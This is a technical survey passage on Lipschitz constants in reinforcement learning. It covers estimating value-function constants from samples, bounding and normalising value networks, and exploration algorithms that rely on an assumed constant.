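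Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the correction does not apply. For such noise, Keslin suggests using the lower confidence bound from the previous section as an estimate of L*.

### Fitting a plane in each cell

*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) presents LCLS, an algorithm that averages out noise over small regions instead of comparing individual pairs of samples. LCLS divides the space into cells, takes several samples in each, and fits a plane to them by least squares. The plane's coefficients estimate the gradient in that cell. Under straight-line distance, the estimate of L* is the length of the longest estimated gradient.

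The method allows unbounded noise, as long as the errors are uncorrelated, with mean zero and finite variance. It also requires samples that are well spread within each cell and an upper bound K on the second partial derivatives. Within a cell of width h, each partial derivative can change by about K · h, so estimating the steepest gradient to within ε takes cells about ε/K wide.

LCLS is also much faster than methods that compare all pairs of samples. For n samples in d dimensions, its running time grows as d²n, while comparing all pairs takes time proportional to dn². For a million samples in six dimensions, this is roughly 36 million operations compared with 6 trillion.

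Huang's thesis reports experiments with four test functions. LCLS needed more samples than the pairwise methods to reach the same accuracy but less computing time when there was noise. On a function with three inputs and bounded noise, LCLS took 8.5 seconds to bring the error below 0.5, while the noise-corrected slope took about 4,000 seconds, even though it had the advantage of being given the exact noise limit. When Huang set that limit 20% too high, the corrected slope showed no sign of converging. LCLS did worse on a function with large second derivatives, as its dependence on K would suggest. Huang did not test functions with more than three inputs because the pairwise methods were already very slow with three.

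### How many samples any method needs

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every estimator, including those that choose each query after seeing earlier results. Take a cube of side M in d dimensions and all functions on it whose second partial derivatives are at most K. To estimate L* to within ε for every such function, an algorithm needs at least

(C · M · K / ε)^d

exact queries. For straight-line distance, C is 1/20.

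A one-dimensional example shows where this comes from. A flat function has Lipschitz constant 0, and a function with a smooth bump whose steepest slope is 2ε has constant 2ε, so an algorithm whose error is always less than ε has to tell them apart. The slope can change at a rate of at most K, so the bump must be at least 8ε/K wide for the slope to rise from 0 to 2ε, fall to −2ε and return to 0. An interval of length M therefore has room for about MK/(8ε) separate bumps, and each query can rule out only one of them. In d dimensions, the number of possible places for a bump grows like (MK/ε)^d.

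Suppose M is 1, K is 1,000 and we want to estimate a constant of about 100 to within 5. Then MK/ε is 200, and the minimum is 10^d queries, which is a hundred in two dimensions, a million in six and 10¹⁷ in 17. LCLS matches the lower bound's growth rate when the values are exact, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor that depends only on the dimension. But this factor is enormous. With the constants in Huang's proof, which Huang notes are not optimised, the guarantee for six dimensions requires more than 10³⁰ cells.

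Noise adds to the cost. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the slope of a plane fitted to N samples in a cell of width h has an error of roughly σ/(h√N). Setting h to ε/K and requiring this error to be at most ε gives N of about σ²K²/ε⁴. In the example, with σ = 1, that is 1,600 samples per cell. Multiplying by the (MK/ε)^d cells gives the rate that Huang and colleagues prove, apart from a logarithm:

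σ² · M^d · K^(d+2) · log(MK/ε) / ε^(d+4)

For small ε, the number of samples has to grow at least this fast if the noise is Gaussian and the samples are uniformly random. This bound applies to the slightly different task of finding a point where the function is nearly at its steepest. LCLS again achieves the best possible rate.

In six dimensions, halving the error in L* therefore takes more than 1,000 times as many noisy samples. For functions with the same smoothness, halving the error in V itself takes only about 32 times as many, as in the earlier table, so the constant is harder to estimate than the function. A learner can predict well on average without knowing the constant. *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (Balázs, 2025) gives an algorithm that penalizes steep functions instead of using a known L*, and achieves the best possible rate for the mean squared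 error, up to logarithmic factors. But its predictions have no guaranteed error bound at any particular state, and L* is needed for such a bound.

### One unknown bound in place of another

If the engineer knows K, LCLS can provide a valid upper bound on L*. With n exact values, its error is at most a known multiple of MK/n^(1/d), so adding that multiple to the estimate gives a value of at least L*. A larger K than necessary loosens the bound but keeps it valid. A similar margin is available for noisy values, but Huang concedes that it can shrink too slowly to be useful in some applications.

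However, the engineer can't estimate K from samples alone either. That would require a limit on the third derivatives, and estimating that limit would require one on the fourth. At some point the engineer has to take a bound from outside the data. If the equations of the task provide a bound on the second derivatives, they may well provide one on L* too.

Many value functions have no finite K, including the round room's, which has kinks, and the river's, which has jumps. At a jump, the fitted slope keeps growing as the cells shrink. If V jumps by 0.1 in the middle of a cell 0.01 wide, the jump adds about 15 to the slope of a line fitted to evenly spread samples. In a cell a tenth as wide, it adds about 150.

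### Why value functions are harder

An optimiser can query the function it is studying, but a reinforcement learner never observes V(s). For a fixed policy, it can follow the policy from s and add up the discounted rewards to get a single return, which is a noisy estimate of V(s). If each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.14 and γ is 0.99, the return has a standard deviation of about 1, as in the example with the spurious slope of 141. Randomness in the transitions adds more noise.

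Bootstrapped targets usually have less noise, but their slopes partly reflect the network that produced them. Suppose the reward is the same everywhere and each step moves every state by the same amount, so the true value function is flat. If the network wrongly has a slope of 50 in some region, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the targets for states one step earlier have a slope of 49.5. An estimator that uses these targets measures the network's error instead of L*.

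The same dependence can make estimates too low early in training. A network for the round room that starts by predicting 0 everywhere gives targets with a slope of 1 per metre. If it learns each set of targets perfectly, the next two sets have maximum slopes of 1.9 and 2.71, and the slope reaches 5.70 only after eight rounds. Even dense, noise-free samples from the first round would give an estimate less than a fifth of the true constant.

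Trajectories also give a poor sample of directions. In a deterministic task, the Bellman equation fixes the difference between consecutive values along a trajectory of the policy:

V(s′) − V(s) = ((1 − γ)V(s) − r) / γ

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then so does (1 − γ)V(s), and the values of consecutive states differ by at most 1/γ, which is 1.01 for γ = 0.99. If a robot moves five centimetres per step, the slope between consecutive states is therefore at most about 20 per metre, however large L* is. Steeper slopes can appear only between nearby states that are many steps apart or on different trajectories. A robot that always drives along the same line beside a drop collects no data on how fast V falls towards the edge.

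The estimators' guarantees from Malherbe and Vayatis and from Chakrabarty and colleagues, like the noisy bound of Huang and colleagues, assume uniformly random samples. States in a trajectory break this assumption because they depend on one another and cluster in the regions the policy visits.

V depends on the policy, so an estimate made before a policy update may not apply afterwards. Pooling old and new returns adds another error. If a state was worth 20 under the old policy and a state 0.01 away is worth 50 under the new one, the pair gives a slope of 3,000, even if both value functions are flat.

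### Estimating the reward and dynamics constants

The alternative is to estimate the reward constant L_r and the dynamics constant L_P, then use the formula L_r / (1 − γL_P), as Tang and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Rewards and next states can be observed after a single step, so this method needs no bootstrapping or summing of many random rewards. Both constants are also defined by comparing states under the same action, so they do not change when the policy does, and data recorded under old policies remains usable.

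But finite data can't give upper bounds on L_r and L_P either, as the previous section explained. The recorded states still come from trajectories, so the data may contain no pairs of states that differ in the direction in which the dynamics separate states fastest. Actions further reduce the number of usable pairs, because each comparison needs two nearby states with the same or nearly the same action.

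Slopes computed from samples also tend to be too low, and the formula magnifies any error in L_P. A safety factor helps little, because with γ = 0.99, multiplying an L_P estimate of 1 by 1.02 brings γL_P above 1, and the formula then gives no bound.

Random transitions push the estimate up. Suppose the next state equals the current state plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The true Lipschitz constant L_P is 1, because shifting the current state shifts the distribution of next states by the same distance. But next states sampled from two starting points 0.01 apart typically differ by about 0.14, which gives a slope of 14.

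The definition of L_P compares distributions, so a proper estimate needs many next states from each starting point. Even then, two finite samples from the same distribution will differ. With Gaussian noise of this size and 100 next states from each of two points, the Wasserstein distance between the samples averages about 0.018 when the underlying distributions are identical. If the points are 0.01 apart, the estimated L_P is 1.8, while the correct ratio is 0. The formula applies only when L_P is below 1.0101.

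## Computing and constraining the constant of a value network

A value network's Lipschitz constant depends only on its weights, which are known, so engineers can prove upper bounds on it without assuming anything about unseen states. Finite data cannot give an upper bound on the true constant L*. Engineers can also reduce the network's constant during training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews methods for both bounding and reducing it.

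### Multiplying the layer norms

The simplest upper bound needs one number per layer. A layer's norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. Rectified linear units never increase the distance between two inputs, so a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_N satisfies

L_net ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖

The product of the layers' norms can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, even with two layers. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, the hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10 and adds them. Both layers have a norm of about 10, so the bound is about 100. The factors cancel, so the network computes max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), which has a constant of √2, or about 1.41. The bound is too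 high because it combines the first layer's largest factor, which applies to x₁, with the second layer's largest factor, which applies to x₂.

Virmaux and Scaman's 2018 method SeqLip corrects for such mismatches by comparing the direction each layer stretches most with the direction the next layer responds to most. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) explains that if these directions were random and the layers very wide, each junction between layers would lower the bound by a factor of π. In trained networks the directions are related, so this factor is not guaranteed.

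Virmaux and Scaman also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. No known algorithm computes it quickly for every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The difficulty comes from the number of linear pieces. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and each combination that can occur has its own gradient. A critic with two hidden layers of 256 units has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. Many of them never occur, but finding out which ones do is part of the computation.

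### Bounds from convex optimisation

A convex relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true constant. The best-known example is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. The only fact it uses about the hidden units is that when a unit's input changes by u, its output changes by an amount v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative.

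For a network with one hidden layer, let x be the difference between two inputs. The inputs to the hidden units then differ by u = W₁x, and the network's outputs differ by W₂v. LipSDP looks for nonnegative weights λᵢ and the smallest number ρ for which

‖W₂v‖² − ρ‖x‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ vᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors x and v. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so ‖W₂v‖² is at most ρ‖x‖² and the network constant is at most √ρ. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. In the example with two hidden units, the weights 0.02 and 200 give ρ = 2, which is exactly right. In general the bound is somewhat too high, because the relaxation also allows changes v that the real units never produce.

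The matrix in this program covers all the layers at once, so computation time rises steeply with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the program into one small problem per layer, which makes computation time proportional to depth. Because users often care about only a small region, the method also bounds the values that each hidden unit can receive when the network's inputs lie in a given ball. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 if its input stays positive throughout the ball and 0 if its input stays negative. Knowing the slopes more precisely lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

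Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 units per layer, with a time limit of one hour. LipSDP exceeded the limit on these networks, so they split each network into ten-layer pieces, ran LipSDP on each piece, and multiplied the resulting bounds. On a 40-layer network, the most accurate version of the new method gave a bound more than ten million times lower than this product. Part of the difference arises because the new method solves an easier problem: it bounds the constant only within a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP bounds it over all inputs.

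The new bounds depend heavily on the size of the ball. For a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of the layer norms was 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient at the centre of the ball had a length of 0.0015, and no valid bound for the ball can be lower than that. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the new bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015. The most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25.

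None of these test networks was a value network, and critics are usually much shallower. Xu and Sivaranjani also tried a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, which is closer to a typical critic. The product of its layer norms was only 236. Even so, the input changes that provably could not alter the classification were on average six times larger with the local bounds than with the product. A local bound is also enough for the network's part of the error bound with two constants, because that part concerns only the change between a data point and a nearby state.

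Some critics have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so any bound must be local. Luo shows that self-attention, the central operation of Transformer networks, is Lipschitz on bounded regions but not on the whole space.

### Gradients at sampled inputs

Automatic differentiation gives the gradient at any input, and the largest gradient norm found is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* compares this bound with the product of layer norms to determine which is closer to the true constant.

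In a small test, the paper trained a classifier on points in a square. The largest gradient norm at the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8 on the Lipschitz constant, and the product bound gave an upper bound of 389.1. Checking a million points throughout the square raised the lower bound only to 144.2. For ResNet50, a large image classifier, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the upper bound was useless. For the smaller ResNet18, the paper mixed the 1,000 images with the largest gradient norms to create a million harder inputs. This increased the gradient norms by less than a factor of two.

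The paper concludes that the lower bound is close to the constant that matters near the data. It attributes this to classifiers being steepest at the boundary between classes, which runs close to the training points. Value networks have no such boundary because they predict numbers, and the paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Maximising over actions can also lead an agent to inputs far from the data. Sampled gradients can therefore show that a critic is too steep, but ruling this out requires an upper bound.

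The constant also changes during training. In a network with 256 units per layer, the lower bound on the constant grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold between initialisation and the end of training. A bound computed at one point in training therefore gives little information about the constant of later versions of the network.

### Fitting noise requires steepness or size

A network may also become steep because it fits noise in its training targets. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy data with few parameters requires a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network with p parameters is trained on n examples whose inputs have length about 1 and are spread out in d dimensions, as on the surface of a sphere. If its mean squared error is below the variance of the noise by a fixed amount, its constant must be at least on the order of

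√(nd / p)

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes bounded weights and targets between −1 and 1.

The proof compares how many functions a network can represent with the probability that any one of them fits the errors in the targets. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with constant L typically varies by only about L/√d, so it is unlikely to fit random errors. Ignoring constants, the probability that a given function of this kind fits the errors in n targets is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the errors, p has to be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the formula.

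A critic with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has about 71,000 parameters. With a million noisy targets, the formula gives a constant of about 15. A network with 17 million parameters could fit the same noise with a constant of about 1.

Experiments with image classifiers partly agree with this. *Some Fundamental Aspects* trained networks of increasing width and found that both bounds rose until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak. When *Some Fundamental Aspects* shuffled more and more of the labels, the lower bound rose as the networks fitted the noise, then fell once there was too much noise to memorise, because the networks learned smoother predictions instead.

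The formula therefore does not apply to a critic that averages over the noise in its targets. It also gives no information about L*. For example, if V is flat and the returns are noisy, a small critic that fits every return must be steep even though L* is 0.

### Spectral normalisation

The most common way to limit the network constant is spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value. Computing this value exactly at every training step would take too long, so most implementations estimate it by power iteration. They store a unit vector u for each layer. At each step they compute Wu and rescale it to length 1 to get a vector v, then compute Wᵀv. The length of Wᵀv is the estimate ρ, and Wᵀv rescaled to length 1 is the u for the next step.

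Suppose W stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and u starts with equal parts of both. The first estimate is 2.86 and the second is 3.00. The method converges quickly when the largest singular value is well above the second largest. One iteration per training step is usually enough, since the weights change slowly and each step starts from the previous u. However, the estimate approaches the true value from below, so a normalised layer can still stretch distances slightly, by a factor of up to 1.05 after the first iteration in this example.

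Many implementations set a limit β and replace W by W / max(1, ρ/β), where ρ is the layer's norm. This scales the norm down to β if it is larger and otherwise leaves the layer unchanged. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, the product of the norms is also at most 1, and the network is 1-Lipschitz. If the limit is 10 per layer, a three-layer network can have a constant of up to 1,000. Normalising only some of the layers does not limit the network's constant, because the norms of the other layers can still grow.

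Clipping every weight to a small interval is simpler and also bounds each layer's norm. But Luo notes that it can reduce what the network can represent and can make gradients vanish or explode.

### Penalties at chosen points

A gradient penalty leaves the weights free and adds a term to the training loss, usually the average of

(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

over sampled inputs x. This discourages steep slopes where the training procedure looks, but a narrow spike between the samples costs nothing. The formula also penalises slopes below 1, so it discourages flat regions.

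The penalty and spectral normalisation became popular in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second scores them. In one version, the second network estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between the two sets of images, so its definition fixes the constant at 1. Value functions have no such built-in constant. Nakamura and colleagues' safety filter, described earlier, uses gradient penalties to smooth its margin function, which its designers are free to shape, but a critic has to match values that the environment determines.

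Local adversarial regularisation looks for the worst nearby input instead of checking the gradient at a single point. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, add to the critic's loss a multiple of

max over s̃ within ε of s of (Q(s̃) − Q(s))²

where Q(s) stands for the critic's prediction at a recorded state and action. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so they add random noise to s, compute the gradient of the squared difference there, and move each coordinate by ε in the direction that increases it. If the result is outside the permitted region, they move it back to the nearest point inside. They use ε = 0.1 in most experiments. The penalty affects only the neighbourhoods of recorded states, so the critic can still change a lot over long distances.

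### Caps that are too low

A tight cap guarantees that some predictions are wrong. If the greatest distance between two states is 1, a 1-Lipschitz network's predictions can span a range of at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the true values may span 100. At the states with the highest and lowest values, the network's errors must together make up the missing 99, so at least one of them is 49.5 or more. In general, if the true values span R and the states are at most D apart, the largest error is at least

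(R − L_net · D) / 2

More data or longer training cannot reduce this error. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removes the limit, but the network's Lipschitz constant may then be 100. Many designs do something similar by leaving the last layer unconstrained.

Limiting each layer separately restricts a network more than limiting the network as a whole. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a network can compute it with two hidden units as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Both layers have a norm of √2, so normalising them turns the function into |x|/2. Luo describes a remedy by Anil and colleagues in which hidden units sort their inputs in small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting preserves the length of the gradient, so the network loses less of its range.

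### One normalised layer in Atari agents

In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues found that normalising every layer made their agents worse. They write that there is no reason to expect the true Q-function to be smooth. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters far more when the ball is close to the paddle.

They therefore normalised only the layer before the output, which has the most weights, and left all other settings unchanged. They tested this on DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and on Categorical DQN, which predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of their mean. They compared the results with Rainbow, which adds five further improvements to Categorical DQN. The table gives scores over 54 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

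| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| Categorical DQN | 779 | 182 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |
| Categorical DQN, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |

A few games with very high scores dominate the means, but the medians rose too. Normalisation made DQN worse in 3 of the 54 games and Categorical DQN worse in 11. The Rainbow scores come from its original paper, and Gogianu and colleagues trained the other agents.

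To test whether smoothness explained the gains, they trained 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They ran the best version of each agent for 100,000 steps and recorded the largest gradient norm of Q with respect to the state. Normalised agents still scored higher, although they were often no smoother than ordinary ones and sometimes less smooth. The correlation between smoothness and score was strong in Space Invaders and absent in Breakout. They also carefully tuned a gradient penalty, which at best made no difference.

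Their own explanation is that normalisation changes the size of the training steps. It divides the gradients that reach the weights by ρ, the layer's largest singular value. The agents use the optimiser Adam, whose steps are proportional to

g / (√q + ε)

where g is a running average of recent gradients, q is a running average of their squares and ε is a small constant. Dividing every gradient by ρ turns this into

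(g/ρ) / (√q/ρ + ε) = g / (√q + ρε)

This is the same as multiplying ε by ρ. If √q is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001, a ρ of 10 reduces the step by 45%. As the weights grow during training, ρ grows too, and the steps shrink further.

Gogianu and colleagues tested this by removing the normalisation and changing only the updates. One variant divided the gradients by ρ and another multiplied ε by ρ. Neither changed the function that the network computed from its weights, so neither limited that function's steepness. On MinAtar, these variants recovered most of the benefit of normalisation and sometimes exceeded it. Dividing the gradients by the singular values of all the hidden layers also worked, although normalising all of those layers prevented learning. This is strong evidence against smoothness as the main cause of the benefit, at least on MinAtar. They did not repeat the test on the full Atari games.

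### Larger critics for robot control

In actor-critic methods, a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. It learns by following the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to the action. The norm of that gradient is at most the critic's Lipschitz constant, so a steep critic can produce large changes in the actor.

In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021), Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger argue that this is why large networks often fail in such methods. They replaced the small networks of SAC, a popular actor-critic algorithm, with deeper ones built from the feedforward blocks of Transformers. Many agents then learned slowly or not at all. In a task where the large network failed, its training loss rose, whereas overfitting would have lowered it. The gradients also grew and spiked suddenly.

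Bjorck and colleagues then normalised every linear layer of the actor and critic except the first and last. On 15 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, the large normalised networks averaged 782 out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps, compared with 641 for the original small networks, and did better on every task. With DDPG, another actor-critic algorithm, normalisation raised the large network's score from 3 to 797 on a task where a one-legged robot has to stand. The small network scored 404.

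These critics are not 1-Lipschitz. Their first and last layers are unconstrained, and each block adds its input to the output of its other branch. Even if that branch has a constant of 1, the block can double distances, so four blocks can multiply them by 16. The blocks also rescale their inputs, which can magnify small differences. Unlike Gogianu and colleagues, Bjorck and colleagues did not test changing only the updates, so their results do not separate the effect of a smoother critic from that of different training steps. Their explanation concerns the critic's gradients and does not require the true Q-function to be smooth.

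### One learned model or seven

Zheng and colleagues study agents that train their critics on a learned model's predictions, where a steep critic magnifies the model's errors. Many such agents train an ensemble of separate models and pick one at random for each prediction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ensembles work well because the variation in their predictions makes the critic smoother.

On a simulated humanoid robot, a single deterministic model and an ensemble of seven probabilistic models had similar prediction errors. The critics trained with the ensemble had a much lower upper bound on their Lipschitz constants, and model errors changed their targets far less. The smaller change in targets is the more convincing finding, since upper bounds can be very loose.

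They then trained agents with one deterministic model and a regularised critic. On five simulated robots, local adversarial regularisation matched or outperformed the ensemble. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final score with about 60% as much interaction. Training on the walking robot took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble and 30 for a single model without regularisation. Spectral normalisation took 54 hours and hardly improved on the unregularised model for the three most complex robots.

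The reason seems to be that the cap affects the whole state space. For the walking robot, spectral normalisation made the critic as insensitive to model errors as the adversarial method did only when the limit per layer was as low as 10, and at that limit the agent scored much worse. Replacing the adversarial search with random noise preserved the critic's flexibility but reduced its sensitivity far less than the search did.

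An experiment with an inverted pendulum shows both sides of this trade-off. As the cap on the network's Lipschitz constant rose from 100 to 1,000, the critic's error in fitting its training targets fell sharply, then levelled off, while the effect of model errors on the targets kept growing. The agent performed best with caps between 1,000 and 4,000, far above the constant of 1 that full spectral normalisation would impose.

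### Good policies from wrong value functions

The best cap depends on how accurate the model is, because a more accurate model makes a steep critic less harmful. The environment's true value function, and therefore L*, stays the same whatever the model's accuracy. Such scores therefore do not establish that the true value function has a constant of at most 4,000, or even that it is Lipschitz.

A score measures the policy, which can be optimal even if the predicted values are badly wrong. Suppose a critic for the swimmer in the river predicts (1 + s)/2 at position s, a function with a Lipschitz constant of ½. A swimmer who follows these predictions always swims right as hard as possible, which is the best policy and gets the highest possible score. But the true value function has jumps, so L* is infinite. At position 0.3, the prediction is 0.65, while the correct value is about 0.25.

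## Acting when the constant is unknown or set wrongly

An agent that learns by trial and error has to decide which untried actions to try. Many algorithms with proven guarantees base this decision on a Lipschitz constant L that the engineer supplies. Data cannot prove that L is large enough, so the engineer may set it too low or too high. If L is too small, the agent can permanently rule out the best action. If L is too large, the agent uses most of its trials to rule out actions that a smaller L would already have excluded.

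### Optimism at a distance

The usual rule is to assign each action the highest value consistent with the data and take the action with the greatest such value. The agent loses nothing if the action is as good as estimated, and otherwise it learns that the action is worse and lowers its estimate.

*Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* applies this rule to deterministic systems, where a single visit reveals the exact reward and next state. The algorithm computes its estimates recursively from the last step of the episode to the first. At each recorded state-action pair, it adds the observed reward to the highest optimistic value at the next state. Call the result Q̃ᵢ. In the *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* version that uses nearest neighbours, the estimate at any other pair is

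min over i of [ Q̃ᵢ + L · d((s, a), (sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

This is the upper envelope from the fourth section, with optimistic estimates in place of known values. It rises with distance from the data, so it leads the agent to try unfamiliar state-action pairs.

When rewards and transitions are random, the agent also has to average over repeated visits. Touati, Ali Taiga and Bellemare (2020), in *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, present an algorithm for this case called ZoomRL. Episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no two state-action pairs are more than 1 apart. For each step of the episode, ZoomRL starts with one ball that covers all pairs. It stores how often the agent has chosen each ball and an optimistic estimate Q̂ of the optimal value at the ball's centre. Each ball B also has an index:

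L · radius(B) + min over B′ of [ Q̂(B′) + L · d(B, B′) ]

where B′ ranges over the balls at least as large as B, and distances run between centres. The first term allows for pairs in B that are better than its centre. The second takes the tightest ceiling that any of these balls puts on the centre's value.

In each state, the agent picks the ball with the highest index among those that contain an available action, then takes a random action from the part of it not covered by smaller balls. It uses the reward and the next state to update the estimate. Once a ball has enough visits that its size matters more than the noise in its data, ZoomRL may add a smaller ball inside it. The partition therefore becomes fine in promising regions and stays coarse in poor ones.

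Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret, the total expected reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy:

Σ [ V*(s_k) − V^(π_k)(s_k) ]

where s_k is the starting state of episode k and π_k is the policy the agent follows in it. Up to logarithmic factors, ZoomRL's regret grows at most as H^(5/2) · K^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the dimension of the space of state-action pairs. The average loss per episode then shrinks as K^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it in six dimensions takes 256 times as many episodes. For deterministic systems the regret grows only as K^((d−1)/d), and halving the average loss takes 64 times as many.

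Touati and colleagues also consider a Q-function that is Lipschitz only up to an error of ε, which adds a term of order HKε to the regret. This term is small when ε is small, but large jumps in value make ε large. In the river with 20 steps left and no discounting, V drops from 1 to 0 at a single point. Every Lipschitz function is wrong by at least ½ near that point, so the extra term is about 10 per episode, although the swimmer can earn at most 1.

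### Better guarantees for long episodes

Recent work has reduced the dependence on the length of the episode. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* builds on the algorithm of Domingues and colleagues, which estimates transitions by averaging over nearby data. Both add a bonus for statistical uncertainty as well as L times distance. The older bonus has the same form whether the next state's value varies a lot or hardly at all. The new one is roughly

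√(variance / count) + H / count + σ

where the variance is that of the estimated next value, the count is the amount of nearby data and σ is the width of the averaging region. The bonus falls quickly wherever outcomes are predictable.

With two state dimensions and one action dimension, the older regret bound grows as H³ · K^(6/7) and the new one as H^1.2 · K^(5/6). For H = 100, the factor in H drops from a million to about 250. ZoomRL's bound grows as K^(4/5), which is slightly better than K^(5/6) and the best possible in this example, but its factor for the same H is 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than ZoomRL's until K reaches 10⁷⁸.

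The engineer still has to supply the reward and dynamics constants, and the theorem requires the dynamics constant to be below 1. The paper's own experiment, Puddle World, meets neither requirement. An agent moves through a square in noisy steps of 0.1, earns 100 in one corner and loses 10 in either of two puddles. The reward jumps at the edge of each region, so there is no finite reward constant to supply. The dynamics constant is 1, as in the round room. The new method still learned fastest and earned the most of the six tested. A version without an exploration bonus stayed near zero because the puddles lie between the start and the goal. These results support the bonus, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee because the experiment doesn't meet its conditions.

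### Dismissed actions and wasted trials

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses a number between 0 and 1, and its best action so far is worth 0.5. It has also tried an action worth 0.2. An untried action 0.1 away from the second one is worth 0.9, so the true constant is at least 7. If the agent assumes L = 1, it calculates that the untried action is worth at most 0.3 and never tries it. It loses 0.4 in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More data do not help, because only trying the action it has ruled out would correct the mistake.

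Now suppose the agent has found the action worth 0.9. Each tried action worth 0.2 rules out all others within 0.7/L of it, a distance of 0.1 for L = 7 and 0.007 for L = 100. If most actions in the interval are worth 0.2, ruling them out takes about 5 trials for L = 7 and 72 for L = 100. On a six-dimensional cube with the maximum metric, it takes about 16,000 trials for L = 7 and 140 billion for L = 100.

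Park, Shin and colleagues (2021) simulated both mistakes in *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity*. Their agent chose among six actions that each pay 1 or 0. One action, at position 0, pays 0.1 on average. The other five are spaced 0.001 apart, from 0.995 to 0.999. The middle one pays 0.2005 on average and its neighbours pay 0.0005, so the true constant is 200.

With L = 0.1, the neighbours' payoffs imply an upper bound of 0.0006 on the middle action's value. An agent that relies on this bound settles on the first action and loses about 0.1 per round, or 5,000 over the simulation's 50,000 rounds. The simulated regret did grow almost linearly. With L = 200 it grew only logarithmically, and an infinite L did about as well, because trying six actions separately adds little regret.

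A large L matters more when there are many actions. In one dimension, the regret bound in Park and colleagues is proportional to the smaller of the number of actions and 8L/Δ + 1, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best payoffs. With a million actions and a Δ of 0.1, the smaller number is 81 when L is 1, 8,001 when L is 100, and a million when L is infinite.

Re-estimating L from the largest observed slope after every round did even worse in the simulation than fixing L at 0.1. A single trial of the best action yields no reward about 80% of the time, which makes the action look like its neighbours and the slope look small. With a small estimate of L, the agent then has no reason to try the action again.

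*Extending graph metrics to hyperspaces of vertex sets* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that also re-estimates a Lipschitz constant, here for the reward function. Its estimate can never exceed the true constant, so the method adds random exploration to avoid rejecting actions too early. Random trials correct the estimate only if they include the good action, which soon happens with six actions but may practically never happen with a narrow peak in six dimensions.

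Park and colleagues instead learn L from earlier tasks of the same kind. They estimate each task's constant, take one of the higher estimates and add a margin. They don't use the highest estimate because noise in a single task could make it far too large. The regret on the next task is then close to that of an agent that knew L. This requires that a known share of the earlier tasks had constants near the upper limit for all tasks, and that the agent tried every action often enough in each earlier task.

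### A finite L for an infinite constant

No finite L is correct in the river, because V jumps. Gottesman and colleagues tested the algorithm for deterministic systems on this task with values of L from about 0.001 to 1,000, and recorded the total reward over 50 episodes. The reward was highest near L = 1. With much larger values, the swimmer spent too many episodes exploring. With much smaller ones, the average reward was low and varied a lot between runs.

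An L of 1 matches the steepest slope of V in their river if individual jumps are ignored, a measure the next section defines. With this L, the ceilings are slightly too low just beyond a jump. This does little harm in the river because V rises to the right overall and the swimmer only has to choose a direction. A small L would do more harm if the best action lay on an isolated peak, as in the simulation with six actions.

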